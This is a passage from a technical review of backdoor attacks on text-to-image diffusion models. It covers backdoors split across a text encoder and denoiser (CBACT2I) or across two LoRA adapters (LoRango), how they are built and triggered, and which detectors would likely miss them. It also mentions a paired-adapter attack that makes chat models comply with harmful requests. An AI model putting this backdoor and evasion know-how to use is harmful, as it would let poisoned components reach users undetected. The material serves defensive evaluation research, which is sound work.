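NaviT2I's accuracy on Rickrolling is almost identical in the SET and NDDL tests, at 88.2% and 88.0%, but its AUROC is 0.999 in the SET test and 0.891 in the NDDL test.

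NDDL's main results table covers five detectors and five attacks, and in all 25 cases the AUROC is within about one percentage point of the accuracy. This is what one would expect if Li and colleagues had calculated AUROC from the detectors' final yes-or-no verdicts and not from their underlying scores. Suppose a detector has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$. A random triggered prompt then ranks above a random harmless one if the detector flags only the triggered one. If both get the same verdict, the tie counts as half:

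$$\text{AUROC} = R(1-F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[RF + (1-R)(1-F)\big] = \frac{R+1-F}{2}$$

This equals the accuracy when half the prompts are triggered. The values within the published pairs differ slightly, so the explanation isn't certain. If it is right, NDDL's AUROC values depend on the thresholds, and comparing them with SET's is misleading.

### The share of triggered prompts

F1 depends on how many of the test prompts contain a trigger. Li and colleagues state that half of the prompts in the BlackMirror test contained one, but the published percentages imply different shares for different detectors. On VillanDiffusion, T2IShield's recall of 88.57% is 31 out of 35 triggered prompts and its FPR of 26.67% is 4 out of 15 clean prompts, so 70% of the prompts counted as triggered. On the same attack, the share works out to 50% for NaviT2I and 36% for BlackMirror.

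A detector that flags every sample would have an F1 of 0.82 if 70% of the test samples were backdoored, 0.67 if 50% were, and 0.53 if 36% were. T2IShield's F1 of 0.89 on VillanDiffusion is higher than BlackMirror's 0.80, but it is only 0.07 above the F1 from flagging every sample in its test set, while BlackMirror's is 0.27 above.

A high share of triggered prompts also raises UFID's F1 on Rickrolling, which is 0.89. The test appears to have had 35 triggered prompts and 15 harmless ones. With equal numbers of each and the same recall and FPR, the F1 would have been 0.77.

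In real use, triggers would probably be much rarer than in any of these tests. Take a detector with 80% recall and a 5% FPR, and run it on 3,000 prompts:

| | 1,500 triggered prompts | 60 triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts caught | 1,200 | 48 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 75 of 1,500 | 147 of 2,940 |
| Precision | 94.1% | 24.6% |
| F1 | 86.5% | 37.6% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.7% |

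The detector behaves the same way in both columns, but when triggers are rare, three out of four flags are wrong. Accuracy still goes up because most prompts are then harmless and the detector passes most of those, and even a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

AUROC hides the problem because it compares one triggered prompt with one harmless prompt, however many there are of each. It also doesn't show where the ranking errors are. Imagine two detectors, both with an AUROC of 0.95:

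- Detector A gives 5% of harmless prompts a higher score than any triggered prompt, and ranks everything else correctly. To catch anything at all, it has to accept an FPR of at least 5%.
- Detector B gives 5% of triggered prompts a lower score than any harmless prompt, and ranks everything else correctly. It can catch 95% of triggered prompts with no false alarms.

With 1,500 triggered prompts out of 3,000, each detector has an F1 of about 0.97 or 0.98 at its best threshold. With 60 triggered prompts, Detector B's F1 is still 0.97, but Detector A's falls to 0.45.

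Recall at a very low FPR would be more informative. In the example with 60 triggered prompts, the FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% to bring F1 back to 86.5%. But measuring such a low rate requires many harmless prompts. NDDL's test used 1,000 per attack, and even if a detector flagged none of them, its true FPR could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. The BlackMirror test seems to have used 15 to 50 harmless prompts per case, which is far too few.

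### Backdoors that leave weaker traces

In the SET test, NaviT2I's AUROC fell from 0.999 on Rickrolling to 0.549 on IBA, an attack designed to leave weaker traces. Both attacks alter the text encoder, so the location of the backdoor doesn't explain the drop. SET's own AUROC fell much less, from 0.996 to 0.929.

Detection scores for IBA differ widely between papers. T2IShield's FTT had an AUROC of 0.94 on IBA in the paper that introduced DAA, but 0.41 in the SET test. DAA-S had an AUROC of 0.98 in the DAA paper and 0.78 in the SET test.

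### Few tests on newer models

Every score in the table comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, two 2022 models with U-Net denoisers. None comes from FLUX, the family that accounted for 69% of the public adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey.

The evidence on transformer denoisers is thin and inconsistent. In the NDDL paper, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.83 for NaviT2I against the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion v3.5. The NaviT2I paper reports scores from about 0.83 to almost 1.00 on the same model, depending on the target. The NDDL figure may be low because of the target, or because that paper's AUROC values follow its accuracy values. In the NDDL tests, UFID was only 42% accurate on v3.5 and 53% accurate on PixArt-α, although it needs no access to the denoiser and so should not depend on the denoiser's design.

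Rickrolling alters a text encoder, not the transformer, so these v3.5 results provide little evidence about detecting backdoors inside a transformer denoiser. The TNC-Detect test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where NaviT2I performed at chance, is more relevant because it used BadT2I, which alters the denoiser.

### What BackdoorDM covers

BackdoorDM's main contribution is a common way to measure attacks. Researchers had measured different backdoors in different ways. The BadT2I group trained a separate classifier for each kind of target, while the EvilEdit group used a general image classifier. Lin and colleagues say the general classifier's categories often don't match the object the backdoor is supposed to produce. BackdoorDM instead uses GPT-4o to answer yes-or-no questions about each picture. For a prompt about a furry cat in an orange suitcase, the questions might be whether there is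 a cat, whether the cat is furry, whether there is a suitcase, whether the suitcase is orange, and whether the cat is in it. Four correct answers out of five give a score of 80%.

The same questions can measure how much of the original request survives when the backdoor is active, which Lin and colleagues call the preservation success rate. This rate could help compare detectors, because T2IShield and UFID work best when the target displaces the rest of the prompt. Detection scores from two papers would not be comparable if the papers tested backdoors with the same name but very different preservation rates.

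Each of the benchmark's nine attacks alters the denoiser or the text encoder, and none needs more than one altered component. Seven are familiar attacks, from BadDiffusion to EvilEdit. The other two, InviBackdoor and BiBadDiff, alter the denoiser. InviBackdoor is the faint-trigger attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, and BiBadDiff uses poisoned training images.

BackdoorDM's general formula for attacks also leaves out combination-only backdoors. Lin and colleagues write the pipeline as one function, $M(y, \epsilon)$, where $y$ is the prompt and $\epsilon$ is the starting noise. A trigger is a change to one or both of these inputs. The formula can describe a backdoor that responds to a word, a noise pattern or both, but it has no input to represent the other components the user has loaded.

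## What does it mean for a backdoor to be spread across components?

A backdoor is spread across components if it acts only when two or more altered components run together. Two published attacks on image generators work this way. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He et al., 2024) splits a backdoor between a text encoder and a denoiser, so that a trigger in the prompt works only if both are altered. *LoRango* (2026) splits one between two LoRA adapters and needs no trigger in the prompt. On SDXL, the two adapters together produced the attacker's target in 98.7% of images, compared with about 3% for either adapter alone.

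Two simpler arrangements are easy to confuse with a backdoor divided among components. In one, an attacker copies the same backdoor into several components, each of which may be able to activate it without the others. In the other, the backdoor is in one component and responds only when several words appear together. The term "composite" adds to the confusion because researchers use it both for triggers made of several words and for backdoors divided among several models.

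### When each kind acts

Suppose a pipeline has two parts, A and B, each of which can be clean or altered. The table shows when each kind of backdoor acts, if it works perfectly. None acts when both parts are clean.

| Part A | Part B | Trigger in prompt | Same backdoor copied into A and B | Several-word trigger, backdoor in A only | Combination plus a prompt trigger | Combination alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
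| Altered | Clean | No | – | – | – | – |
| Altered | Clean | Yes | Acts | Acts | – | – |
| Clean | Altered | No | – | – | – | – |
| Clean | Altered | Yes | Acts | – | – | – |
| Altered | Altered | No | – | – | – | Acts |
| Altered | Altered | Yes | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts |

Testing a component with clean partners covers only the first four rows. A combination-only backdoor never activates in those rows, even if the tester happens to type the right trigger.

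Real backdoors work some of the time, so a number is more useful than a yes or no. *LoRango* compares four runs that use the same prompt and starting noise:

$$I = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0$$

Here $y$ is a measurement of the result, and the subscript shows which altered parts are loaded ($y_0$ means neither). The paper applies the formula to generated images and to the denoiser's internal values, but it also works for attack success rates. If each part alone succeeds 100% of the time, and the pair does too, $I$ is $100-100-100+0$, or $-100$ percentage points. $I$ is 0 if each part contributes 50 points, and $+100$ if only the combination works. The adapter pair in *LoRango* scores $98.7-2.8-3.4+0=92.5$ on SDXL and 89.5 on Stable Diffusion v1.5, so nearly all of its effect depends on the combination.

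### One backdoor copied into several encoders

The backdoors that Chen and colleagues put into Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders are copies, because every altered encoder had the same trigger and target. For the object swap, the copies in the other two encoders added nothing to the one in CLIP-G. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier attack, TWIST, which altered only one of FLUX's two text encoders to turn a dog into a cat.

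Their backdoor that replaces the whole picture is harder to classify, because it worked reliably only with several altered encoders. It looks partly like a combination-only backdoor if judged by success rates alone.

The difference is that each altered encoder, on its own, already gives a triggered prompt the target's embedding. If only one of the three encoders is altered, the denoiser receives one description of the target and two of the picture the user asked for, and the two clean encoders probably outweigh the altered one.

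Success rates can mislead here. Suppose each altered encoder moves the picture a third of the way towards the target, and a judge counts anything past halfway as a success. One altered encoder then succeeds 0% of the time and two succeed 100%, which gives an $I$ of $+100$ points. If we measure distance moved instead, $I$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}=0$, because each encoder contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. A finer measurement than success or failure can therefore expose a copied backdoor in a single component, even when that component never produces a recognisable target.

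### A trigger made of several words

A trigger can also have several parts while the backdoor stays in one component. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a single model for each of their backdoors, including one in which "president" and "writing" together produce a bald president with a red tie. They wanted the bias to appear only when the prompt contained both trigger words, but one word was sometimes enough. The table gives the share of pictures with the target feature, and its one-word figures average the separate results for the two words.

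| Trigger words and target | Backdoored model, one word | Backdoored model, both words | Clean model, one word | Clean model, both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "professor" and "cinematic": a female professor | 49% | 69% | 15% | 9% |
| "doctor" and "reading": a dark-skinned doctor | 33% | 81% | 13% | 18% |
| "Einstein" and "writing": Einstein in a top hat | 10% | 47% | 7% | 7% |

The Einstein backdoor came closest to requiring both words. The professor backdoor produced much of its effect with only one word, so a tester who tried single words could have noticed it.

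Another group, also Chen and colleagues, imposed more conditions on the prompt. Their trigger is a meaning with four parts, and they trained the model to behave normally when a prompt contains only some of them. The backdoor changes only the key and value matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. It succeeded in 100% of their tests, while the detection rates of T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I ranged from 2% to 25.8%. A backdoor can therefore evade these detectors without being spread across components.

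Both kinds of multi-part trigger are hard to find because there are so many possible prompts. But if a tester typed the right words, the backdoored denoiser would still misbehave with a clean text encoder and no adapters. Testing the denoiser alone can therefore reveal its backdoor in principle, which isn't true of a backdoor that works only when components are combined.

The word "component" can also mean a section of the input text rather than a separately distributed part of a model. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues scatter the parts of a trigger over several of these "prompt components".

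### A text encoder and a denoiser that must both be altered

CBACT2I, an attack by Jiang and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), is a combination-only backdoor that also needs a trigger in the prompt. It targets people who assemble a pipeline from parts, for instance by pairing a text encoder for another language with a denoiser that generates images in a particular style.

The trigger is either the word "McDonald" or a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". When the prompt contains the trigger, the altered text encoder changes one of the vectors in the prompt's embedding, and the altered denoiser responds to that change by producing the target. The backdoor needs both altered components, because a clean encoder doesn't make this change and a clean denoiser hasn't learned to respond to it.

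Splitting the backdoor between the text encoder and the denoiser also lets an attacker target one exact picture, which is hard to do by altering the encoder alone. In CBACT2I, the denoiser has learned to generate the picture, and the encoder only has to output the signal that triggers it.

Jiang and colleagues tested two targets on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a fixed cartoon image and the style of Van Gogh. For the cartoon, they measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. For the style, they trained a classifier and counted how often it recognised Van Gogh's style in the generated images. All results in the table are for prompts containing the trigger.

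| Trigger | Target | Both parts altered | Altered denoiser, clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "McDonald" | Cartoon | SSIM 0.948 | SSIM 0.120 |
| "McDonald" | Van Gogh style | ASR 93.9% | ASR 8.6% |
| Cyrillic letter | Cartoon | SSIM 0.944 | SSIM 0.101 |
| Cyrillic letter | Van Gogh style | ASR 94.2% | ASR 4.9% |

The similarity to the cartoon is about 0.95 with both altered parts and averages 0.11 with a clean encoder. The paper gives no figure for a fully clean pipeline, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters. The omission matters more for the style target, because without a clean pipeline's rate there is no way to tell whether the 5% to 9% comes from a weakly active backdoor, classifier mistakes, or pictures that happen to look painted. The classifier was more than 98% accurate, so mistakes could plausibly explain a good part of it.

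The evidence for the opposite pairing, an altered encoder with a clean denoiser, is weaker. The 2024 version states only that this pairing leads to the same conclusions. The revision shows pictures in which the backdoor stays inactive, but gives no similarity score or success rate for triggered prompts.

The missing measurement, which pairs an altered encoder with a clean denoiser, would have been the more informative of the two. In that pairing, the signal reaches the denoiser and might disturb the picture slightly, whereas an altered denoiser paired with a clean encoder never receives the signal, so its backdoor predictably stays inactive. A careful user would also create the missing pairing by trying a downloaded encoder in an otherwise clean pipeline. Without this measurement, the sum $I$ can't be calculated for CBACT2I.

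The encoder probably does little visible harm on its own, judging by the pictures. The signal is a small change, and Jiang and colleagues report that it leaves a triggered prompt's embedding closer to the original than Rickrolling does. Rickrolling needs a large change because it has to turn the whole prompt into a different request.

One pair of altered parts can also hold several backdoors. With ten different triggers in the same pair, the backdoors' success rate and the quality of ordinary pictures fell only slightly. The targets can be subtler than a cartoon. In one version, the word "doctor" always produces a white male doctor, which fits the prompt and which most users would not see as a fault.

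*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack, MergeBackdoor, tested on image classifiers and language models. The attack succeeds no more often than random guessing in each separate model, but nearly always succeeds after someone merges them.

### Two adapters that act only as a pair

*LoRango*, from September 2026, needs no trigger in the prompt because loading a second adapter alongside the first activates the backdoor. Each adapter is an ordinary LoRA file that works with standard software and does something useful alone, such as adding a subject or a style. When a user loads both, the picture changes in a way the user didn't ask for, whatever the prompt.

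The paper calls the two adapters the Signature and the Payload. The Signature adds a faint pattern to the values inside the denoiser. The Payload adds two responses that normally cancel out. The pattern upsets this balance, and what remains of the responses redirects the picture.

Two fixed files can do this even though the software adds both sets of weight changes to the base model, because some of the denoiser's layers multiply one internal value by another, so the effects on its output don't add up in the same way. Suppose a layer outputs $u \times v$ and both values are normally 0. The Signature raises $u$ to 1 and the Payload raises $v$ to 1. Either adapter alone leaves the output at 0, since $1\times 0=0$, but together they produce $1\times 1=1$. If the layer added the two values instead, each adapter would have the same effect with or without the other, and $I$ would be 0. Real internal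 values are rarely 0, which is why the Payload needs responses that cancel.

The main test used 3,000 images for each figure in the table, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging whether each image showed the target.

| Adapters loaded | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| A clean version of either adapter | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered Signature only | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Altered Payload only | 4.6% | 3.4% |
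| Both altered adapters | 97.9% | 98.7% |

The rates for single adapters are low, but they are probably not mistakes by the judge, which found the target in none of the images made with clean versions. One altered adapter on its own seems to produce the target occasionally. At a rate of 2.8%, a tester who generated 100 images with the altered Signature on SDXL would have a 94% chance of seeing the target at least once ($1-0.972^{100}\approx 0.94$). Recognising it would be harder, because the tester wouldn't know what the target was and clean models also produce the occasional wrong picture.

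*LoRango* also tested four kinds of target on SDXL, with 100 images each. The pair succeeded in 100% of cases when it changed the main object, 98% when it changed the style, and 99% each when it changed the material and when it disrupted the scene's structure. Harmful targets were somewhat less reliable. The researchers combined each of the four kinds with six categories of explicit or disturbing content, such as nudity and gore, and the success rate was at least 80% in 17 of the 24 combinations.

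Each adapter alone produced pictures very close to those of its clean version, and this depends on the cancelling responses. When the researchers removed the part of the cancellation that hides leftover effects on the output, the pair still worked 97% of the time, but the pixel error of a single adapter was about 14 times as high. A pair can therefore still work when its adapters are less well hidden, so a less carefully made pair could be much easier to detect by checking one adapter at a time.

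### How specific the pairing is

If any two altered adapters could activate the backdoor together, users would encounter it more often and it would be easier to discover. To test whether mismatched adapters activate it, the researchers made four pairs and loaded every Signature with every Payload. They ran 100 cases for each of the 12 mismatched combinations, and 6 of the 1,200 cases (0.5%) produced the target. Five of those six involved the same Payload, which changes the main object.

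This 0.5% rate is oddly low, because a mismatched pair includes an altered Payload, which alone produced the target 3.4% of the time on SDXL in the main test. The two experiments may have used different prompts or counted successes differently. The low rate is good evidence that the pairing is specific, but it doesn't show that adding the wrong partner makes an altered adapter safer.

With eight pairs, there were no activations in 5,600 mismatched cases. But the altered adapters in that set also differed about twice as much from their clean versions, measured by pixel error, so the researchers treat the set of four as their main version.

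### Other adapters, other models

People often load several adapters at once, but doing so didn't reliably stop the backdoor. With four unrelated adapters added, the matched pairs still succeeded in 87% to 99% of cases, with the largest drop for the style target. The pairs also worked without retraining on RealVisXL, a fine-tuned relative of SDXL, succeeding in 95% to 100% of cases. Changing the guidance scale, resolution, adapter strength or number of sampling steps left success between 81% and 99%.

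There is much less evidence for newer models. *LoRango* reports success rates of 95% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX, based on only 20 images each (19 and 16 successes). The true rate could plausibly be from 75% to nearly 100% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 56% to 94% on FLUX. In the same test, MasqLoRA, the single-adapter backdoor that needs a trigger phrase, succeeded 20% and 25% of the time.

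The comparison on these two models also doesn't report success rates for each adapter loaded alone. It shows that the pair can redirect images made by a transformer denoiser, but not that each adapter is inactive on its own, as a combination-only backdoor requires. This matters because most of the public adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues were for FLUX.

The same idea appeared earlier in language models. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, March 2026) tested two adapters on three chat models. With either adapter alone, the models refused every harmful request in a standard test, but with both, they complied with 98% to 100% of the requests according to one judge and 80% to 91% according to another.

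All of these attacks require someone to combine the altered parts. On a site with tens of thousands of adapters, few users would pick a matching pair by chance. Ding expects an attacker to present the adapters as a complementary set, or to recommend in the documentation using them together.

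## Do existing detectors catch backdoors that need a combination of components?

Existing detectors can catch a backdoor that needs a combination of components when a word in the prompt triggers it and the target replaces the whole image. In what seems to be the only direct test, three detectors had F1 scores of 87% to 98% on a backdoor of this kind, but only 14% to 17% when the target was a style. Nobody seems to have published a test on adapters that activate simply because somebody loads them together, and most existing methods would probably miss them.

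### The one direct test

Jiang and colleagues tested T2IShield's two detectors (FTT and CDA) and UFID on CBACT2I, their backdoor divided between a text encoder and a denoiser. They used 3,000 prompts, 60 of which contained the trigger. They kept FTT's original threshold of 2.5. For UFID, they generated 15 variations of each prompt instead of the default four and set the threshold using 3,000 harmless prompts. For comparison, they also ran the detectors on Rickrolling, which alters only the text encoder. The table gives F1 in percent.

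| Detector | CBACT2I, fixed image | Rickrolling, whole prompt replaced | CBACT2I, style | Rickrolling, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 97.5 | 97.6 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 93.6 | 95.2 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| UFID | 87.2 | 88.5 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

The scores for the two attacks differ by at most 1.6 points when the targets are of a similar kind, but scores differ by 71 to 83 points between the two kinds of target. The kind of target therefore explains these results much better than the division into two components. Jiang and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that all three detectors work best when the trigger affects the entire image, while a change of style leaves most of the content in place.

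Other tests on backdoors in a single component support the same conclusion. In Li and colleagues' evaluation of BlackMirror, T2IShield caught 89% of the prompts that triggered VillanDiffusion's fixed image, but only 32% of those that triggered Rickrolling's black-and-white style and 4% of those that triggered BadT2I's. A backdoor in one component can also defeat all three detectors. In the SET test by Li and colleagues, FTT, CDA and UFID all did worse than guessing on IBA, which alters only the text encoder. UFID's AUROC was 0.14.

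CBACT2I and Rickrolling differ in more than the number of altered components, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. A better control would put the same trigger and Van Gogh target into a denoiser alone.

The high scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier results. With 60 triggered prompts and 2,940 harmless ones, an F1 of 97.5% means roughly 59 caught and 2 false alarms, a false positive rate below 0.1%. In the T2IShield paper, FTT wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless prompts on Rickrolling at the same threshold. That rate would give about 235 false alarms here and an F1 of at most 34%. The harmless prompts may have been unusually easy to classify, or the researchers may have calculated F1 on a different mixture of prompts. This doubt affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between the two attacks.

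The low scores are ambiguous too. FTT could have scored 14.3% by catching 5 triggered prompts with 5 false alarms, or by catching 30 with 330 false alarms. The first seems more likely if FTT really had so few false alarms on the fixed-image backdoor.

### How stealthy is CBACT2I?

The paper claims that CBACT2I is highly stealthy against state-of-the-art detectors. Its results contradict this for the fixed-image target. For the style target, the claim holds against the three detectors tested, but the style version of Rickrolling, a 2022 attack, evaded them about equally well. The 2025 revision cites DAA and an early version of NaviT2I but doesn't test CBACT2I against either.

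NaviT2I would probably do better on the style target. In the BlackMirror test, Li and colleagues found that NaviT2I caught 86% and 84% of triggered prompts for the two black-and-white backdoors that T2IShield mostly missed, with false positive rates of 8% and 6%. With 60 triggered prompts in 3,000, even these results would give an F1 of only about 30% to 35%, so CBACT2I's low F1 scores for style are partly due to how rare the triggers were.

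Jiang and colleagues also tried ONION, a filter that removes words that look out of place in a sentence, on both of CBACT2I's triggers.

| ONION setting | Removal rate, Cyrillic letter | Removal rate, "McDonald" | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | 26% | 12% | 26.1–26.3 | 18.3–18.8 |
| Strictest | 31% | 26% | 21.5–22.0 | 23.0–23.1 |

If the removal rate is the share of triggers removed, ONION missed about 70% of them even at its strictest setting. That setting also made the images worse, lowering the CLIP score and raising the FID. ONION is clearly a poor defence here, but the result is not evidence about backdoors that need a combination of components, because ONION checks only the prompt. It would remove "McDonald" equally often if the whole backdoor were in one component. A simple rule against mixing alphabets within a word should catch the Cyrillic letter much more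 reliably.

The paper's other evidence of stealth is that the trigger barely changes a prompt's embedding. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a prompt with and without the trigger was 0.93 for CBACT2I, compared with 0.26 for Rickrolling. This should help against a defender who compares whole embeddings, but it might make CBACT2I easier for NaviT2I to detect. NaviT2I divides the change in the denoiser's activations by the distance between the two embeddings. For embeddings of equal length $\ell$, that distance is

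$$\ell\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the similarity. This gives $0.38\,\ell$ for CBACT2I and $1.22\,\ell$ for Rickrolling. For the same change in activations, the trigger word's value would be about three times as high for CBACT2I.

### What nobody has tested

Jiang and colleagues argue that CBACT2I's components can escape detection because each stays dormant without the other. They tested this by generating images, but ran no detector on the altered encoder with a clean denoiser or on the altered denoiser with a clean encoder.

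They also built versions with subtler targets but ran no detector on them. With "doctor" as the trigger, 97% of 100 images showed a white doctor. With "dog", 98% contained bloody content, and with "electric car", 94% showed a Tesla logo. The "doctor" backdoor would be especially hard to detect from the images, since each one matches its prompt.

There is even less evidence on LoRango, the pair of adapters that needs no trigger in the prompt. The *LoRango* paper measures how often the pair activates and how closely each adapter's images match those of a clean version. It concludes that inspecting adapters individually cannot reliably show whether a combination is safe. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test any inspection method.

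Later work on detectors has not filled these gaps. Liu and Zhang tested 15 backdoor settings from ten attacks, and Li and colleagues tested NDDL on five attacks. Both papers date from September 2026, and neither includes CBACT2I or LoRango. LoRango's omission is understandable because it appeared that same month, but CBACT2I had been public since 2024. For the untested cases, we can only infer a detector's performance from how it works.

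### Searching the noise for a trigger that isn't there

Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion would probably miss both kinds of combination, just as they miss ordinary prompt triggers, because neither CBACT2I nor LoRango needs anything unusual in the starting noise.

Elijah could detect a backdoor by accident if a pair of adapters turned every image into the same picture, because its check for similar images would come out positive whatever pattern the search had found. But LoRango's four tested targets change the main object, the style, the material or the structure of the scene, so images from different noise samples should still vary.

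### When the calibration runs contain the backdoor

NaviT2I, SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL calibrate on the suspect pipeline, so if both LoRango adapters are already loaded, the backdoor is active in nearly all the calibration runs.

Suppose that harmless prompts have an average score of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on a clean pipeline, and that the active pair adds the same amount $D$ to every score. A detector that sets its threshold $m$ standard deviations above the calibration average will then flag a prompt with an original score of $s$ if

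$$s + D \;>\; (\mu + D) + m\sigma$$

$D$ cancels, so the detector flags the same share of prompts as it would on a clean pipeline, however strong the backdoor is.

SET and NDDL would remove the shift even before they set a threshold. SET subtracts each measurement's average over the calibration prompts and divides by its standard deviation. Li and colleagues describe a similar step in NDDL that uses the median and the typical distance from it. If the pair shifted a measurement equally for every prompt, the adjusted numbers would match those from a clean pipeline. A real shift would vary between prompts, but the detector would be calibrated to treat that variation as normal too.

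Liu and Zhang got weak results on MasqLoRA with the prompt-checking version of TokenScanner, which may show a milder form of the problem. They blame a loss of contrast caused by including the adapters' legitimate activation words in both the calibration prompts and the harmless test prompts. However, the detector caught every triggered prompt for PoisonLoRA, another adapter backdoor, with activation words included in the same way. They report no calibration without these words, so the size of the effect is unknown.

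Calibrating before loading the second adapter would preserve the contrast, but harmless adapters also change how a model behaves. The table shows this difficulty with invented numbers. Before the second adapter is loaded, scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 13.

| Second adapter | Average score afterwards | Flagged with the old threshold | Flagged after recalibration |
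|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, small effect | 11 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Harmless, strong style | 14 | 84% | 0.13% |
| Matching half of a backdoor | 15 | 98% | 0.13% |

With the old threshold, the detector reacts to both the backdoor and the strong style. After recalibration, it reacts to neither.

T2IShield and DAA avoid contaminated calibration by taking their thresholds from other models, but they would probably still miss LoRango, which has no trigger word to disturb the attention maps. According to the *LoRango* paper, the hidden changes are in the denoiser's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the picture separately and do not read the prompt. These changes could indirectly affect later attention maps, but it is unclear whether the effect would resemble what these detectors measure.

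CBACT2I does not cause the same calibration problem. Ordinary captions rarely contain "McDonald" or a stray Cyrillic letter, so the calibration runs would be normal and a triggered prompt could stand out. Even a common trigger such as "dog" should rarely matter for NaviT2I's threshold, because by the earlier calculation for contaminated prompts, about 41% of the calibration prompts would have to contain the trigger before it could go undetected.

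NaviT2I, SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL could therefore all plausibly detect CBACT2I in the assembled pipeline. The cartoon should be easier to detect than the Van Gogh style, since these detectors generally work best when the whole image changes.

### Checking the image against the prompt

BlackMirror has the best chance of detecting LoRango because its threshold is fixed and a mismatch between prompt and image remains visible even if every image has one.

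The mismatch also has to persist across BlackMirror's five extra images. With four unrelated adapters loaded, the *LoRango* pair that changes the main object succeeded in 99% of cases, and the style pair in 87%. If each image were independent, the target would appear in all five about 95% of the time for the object pair and about 50% for the style pair. Actual detection would probably be lower, because these two estimates assume that BlackMirror's vision-language model almost always recognises the target.

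LoRango is much easier to test for than a backdoor with a rare trigger word if the tester runs the assembled pipeline, because any ordinary prompt activates the pair. At BlackMirror's average false positive rate of 15%, ten prompts would produce one or two flags on a clean pipeline, but might produce nine or ten on a pipeline with an active object-swapping pair.

BlackMirror is less likely to detect the other targets. A style change that it flags could come from a harmless style adapter. It has no check for materials, and turning a wooden chair into a glass one leaves the list of objects unchanged. A disrupted scene might be easier to detect if the disruption makes objects from the prompt unrecognisable.

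BlackMirror would probably flag CBACT2I's cartoon. In the test by Li and colleagues, BlackMirror caught every prompt that triggered VillanDiffusion's fixed image, though with many false alarms. It might detect the Van Gogh style as an oil painting, one of the six styles on its list, but it would probably miss the white doctor.

UFID would be less useful than BlackMirror for detecting LoRango, because none of the four tested targets makes the images nearly identical, and UFID's calibration runs would also contain the backdoor.

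### Inspecting one component at a time

A LoRango adapter looks almost normal on its own. The *LoRango* paper measures the distance between CLIP embeddings of images from each altered adapter and images from its clean version. This distance was 0.008 to 0.013 for single adapters and 0.16 to 0.25 for the matched pairs. A defender normally couldn't make this comparison, because the attacker doesn't publish the clean version.

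File size doesn't help much with detection either. On SDXL, each altered adapter had 6.4 million parameters, compared with 5.8 million for its clean version. Ordinary adapters vary in size by much more than this, depending on their rank and the layers they change.

TokenScanner would probably miss these adapters because LoRango has no trigger word for it to find. In the denoiser, TokenScanner also examines only cross-attention weights, while LoRango uses the attention layers for the adapter's advertised function and puts the hidden changes elsewhere. TokenScanner should therefore give the altered adapter nearly the same score as its clean version.

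Inspecting the encoder is more promising for CBACT2I, because the altered encoder changes its output whenever the prompt contains the trigger, even when the denoiser is clean and the images show no sign of the backdoor. A defender with a clean copy of the encoder could detect this by comparing the two encoders' embeddings, as long as one of the test prompts contained the trigger.

Existing checks might still examine the wrong part of the text encoder's output. Chen and Zhu measured distortion around Rickrolling's target, which they attribute to training that pulls triggered prompts towards it. CBACT2I's encoder produces a signal for the denoiser instead of the embedding of a style or object, so there is little reason to expect distortion around "Van Gogh". TokenScanner's text-encoder scan compares only the vector at each candidate token's own position, while Jiang and colleagues put their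 signal in the first vector of the embedding. Comparing all the vectors for every token in the dictionary might work better, though an encoder personalised for a harmless purpose would also respond differently to some words.

Running the altered denoiser with a clean encoder should not reveal the backdoor, because the clean encoder never sends the signal. Checking the denoiser's weights might reveal it, but nobody has tested a weight check on this backdoor.

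### Detector by detector

In the table, "measured" means somebody ran the detector on CBACT2I, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the detector works. All LoRango entries are inferred.

| Detector family | Where it assumes the backdoor sits | Combination plus a prompt trigger (CBACT2I) | Combination as the only trigger (LoRango) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trigger searches: Elijah, *TERD*, PureDiffusion | Denoiser, activated by a pattern in the starting noise | Probably miss it (inferred) | Probably miss it (inferred) |
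| Attention maps with thresholds from other models: T2IShield, DAA | Any component that makes a prompt disturb attention | T2IShield: F1 of 94–98% for a fixed image, 14% for a style (measured). DAA: uncertain (inferred) | Probably miss it, as no word causes the disturbance (inferred) |
| Internal signals calibrated on the suspect pipeline: NaviT2I, SET, TNC-Detect, NDDL | Any component that makes a triggered prompt run differently from harmless ones | Probably catch a fixed image, less reliably a style (inferred) | Probably miss it, as the calibration runs contain the backdoor (inferred) |
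| Similarity between images: UFID | No particular component | F1 of 87% for a fixed image, 17% for a style (measured) | Probably misses the four tested targets (inferred) |
| Mismatch between prompt and image: BlackMirror | No particular component | Probably catches a fixed image, possibly a style (inferred) | Probably catches a swapped object, possibly a style or disrupted scene, and misses a material (inferred) |
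| Word filter: ONION | No particular component, but an out-of-place word in the prompt | Removal rate of 12–31% (measured) | No trigger word to remove (inferred) |
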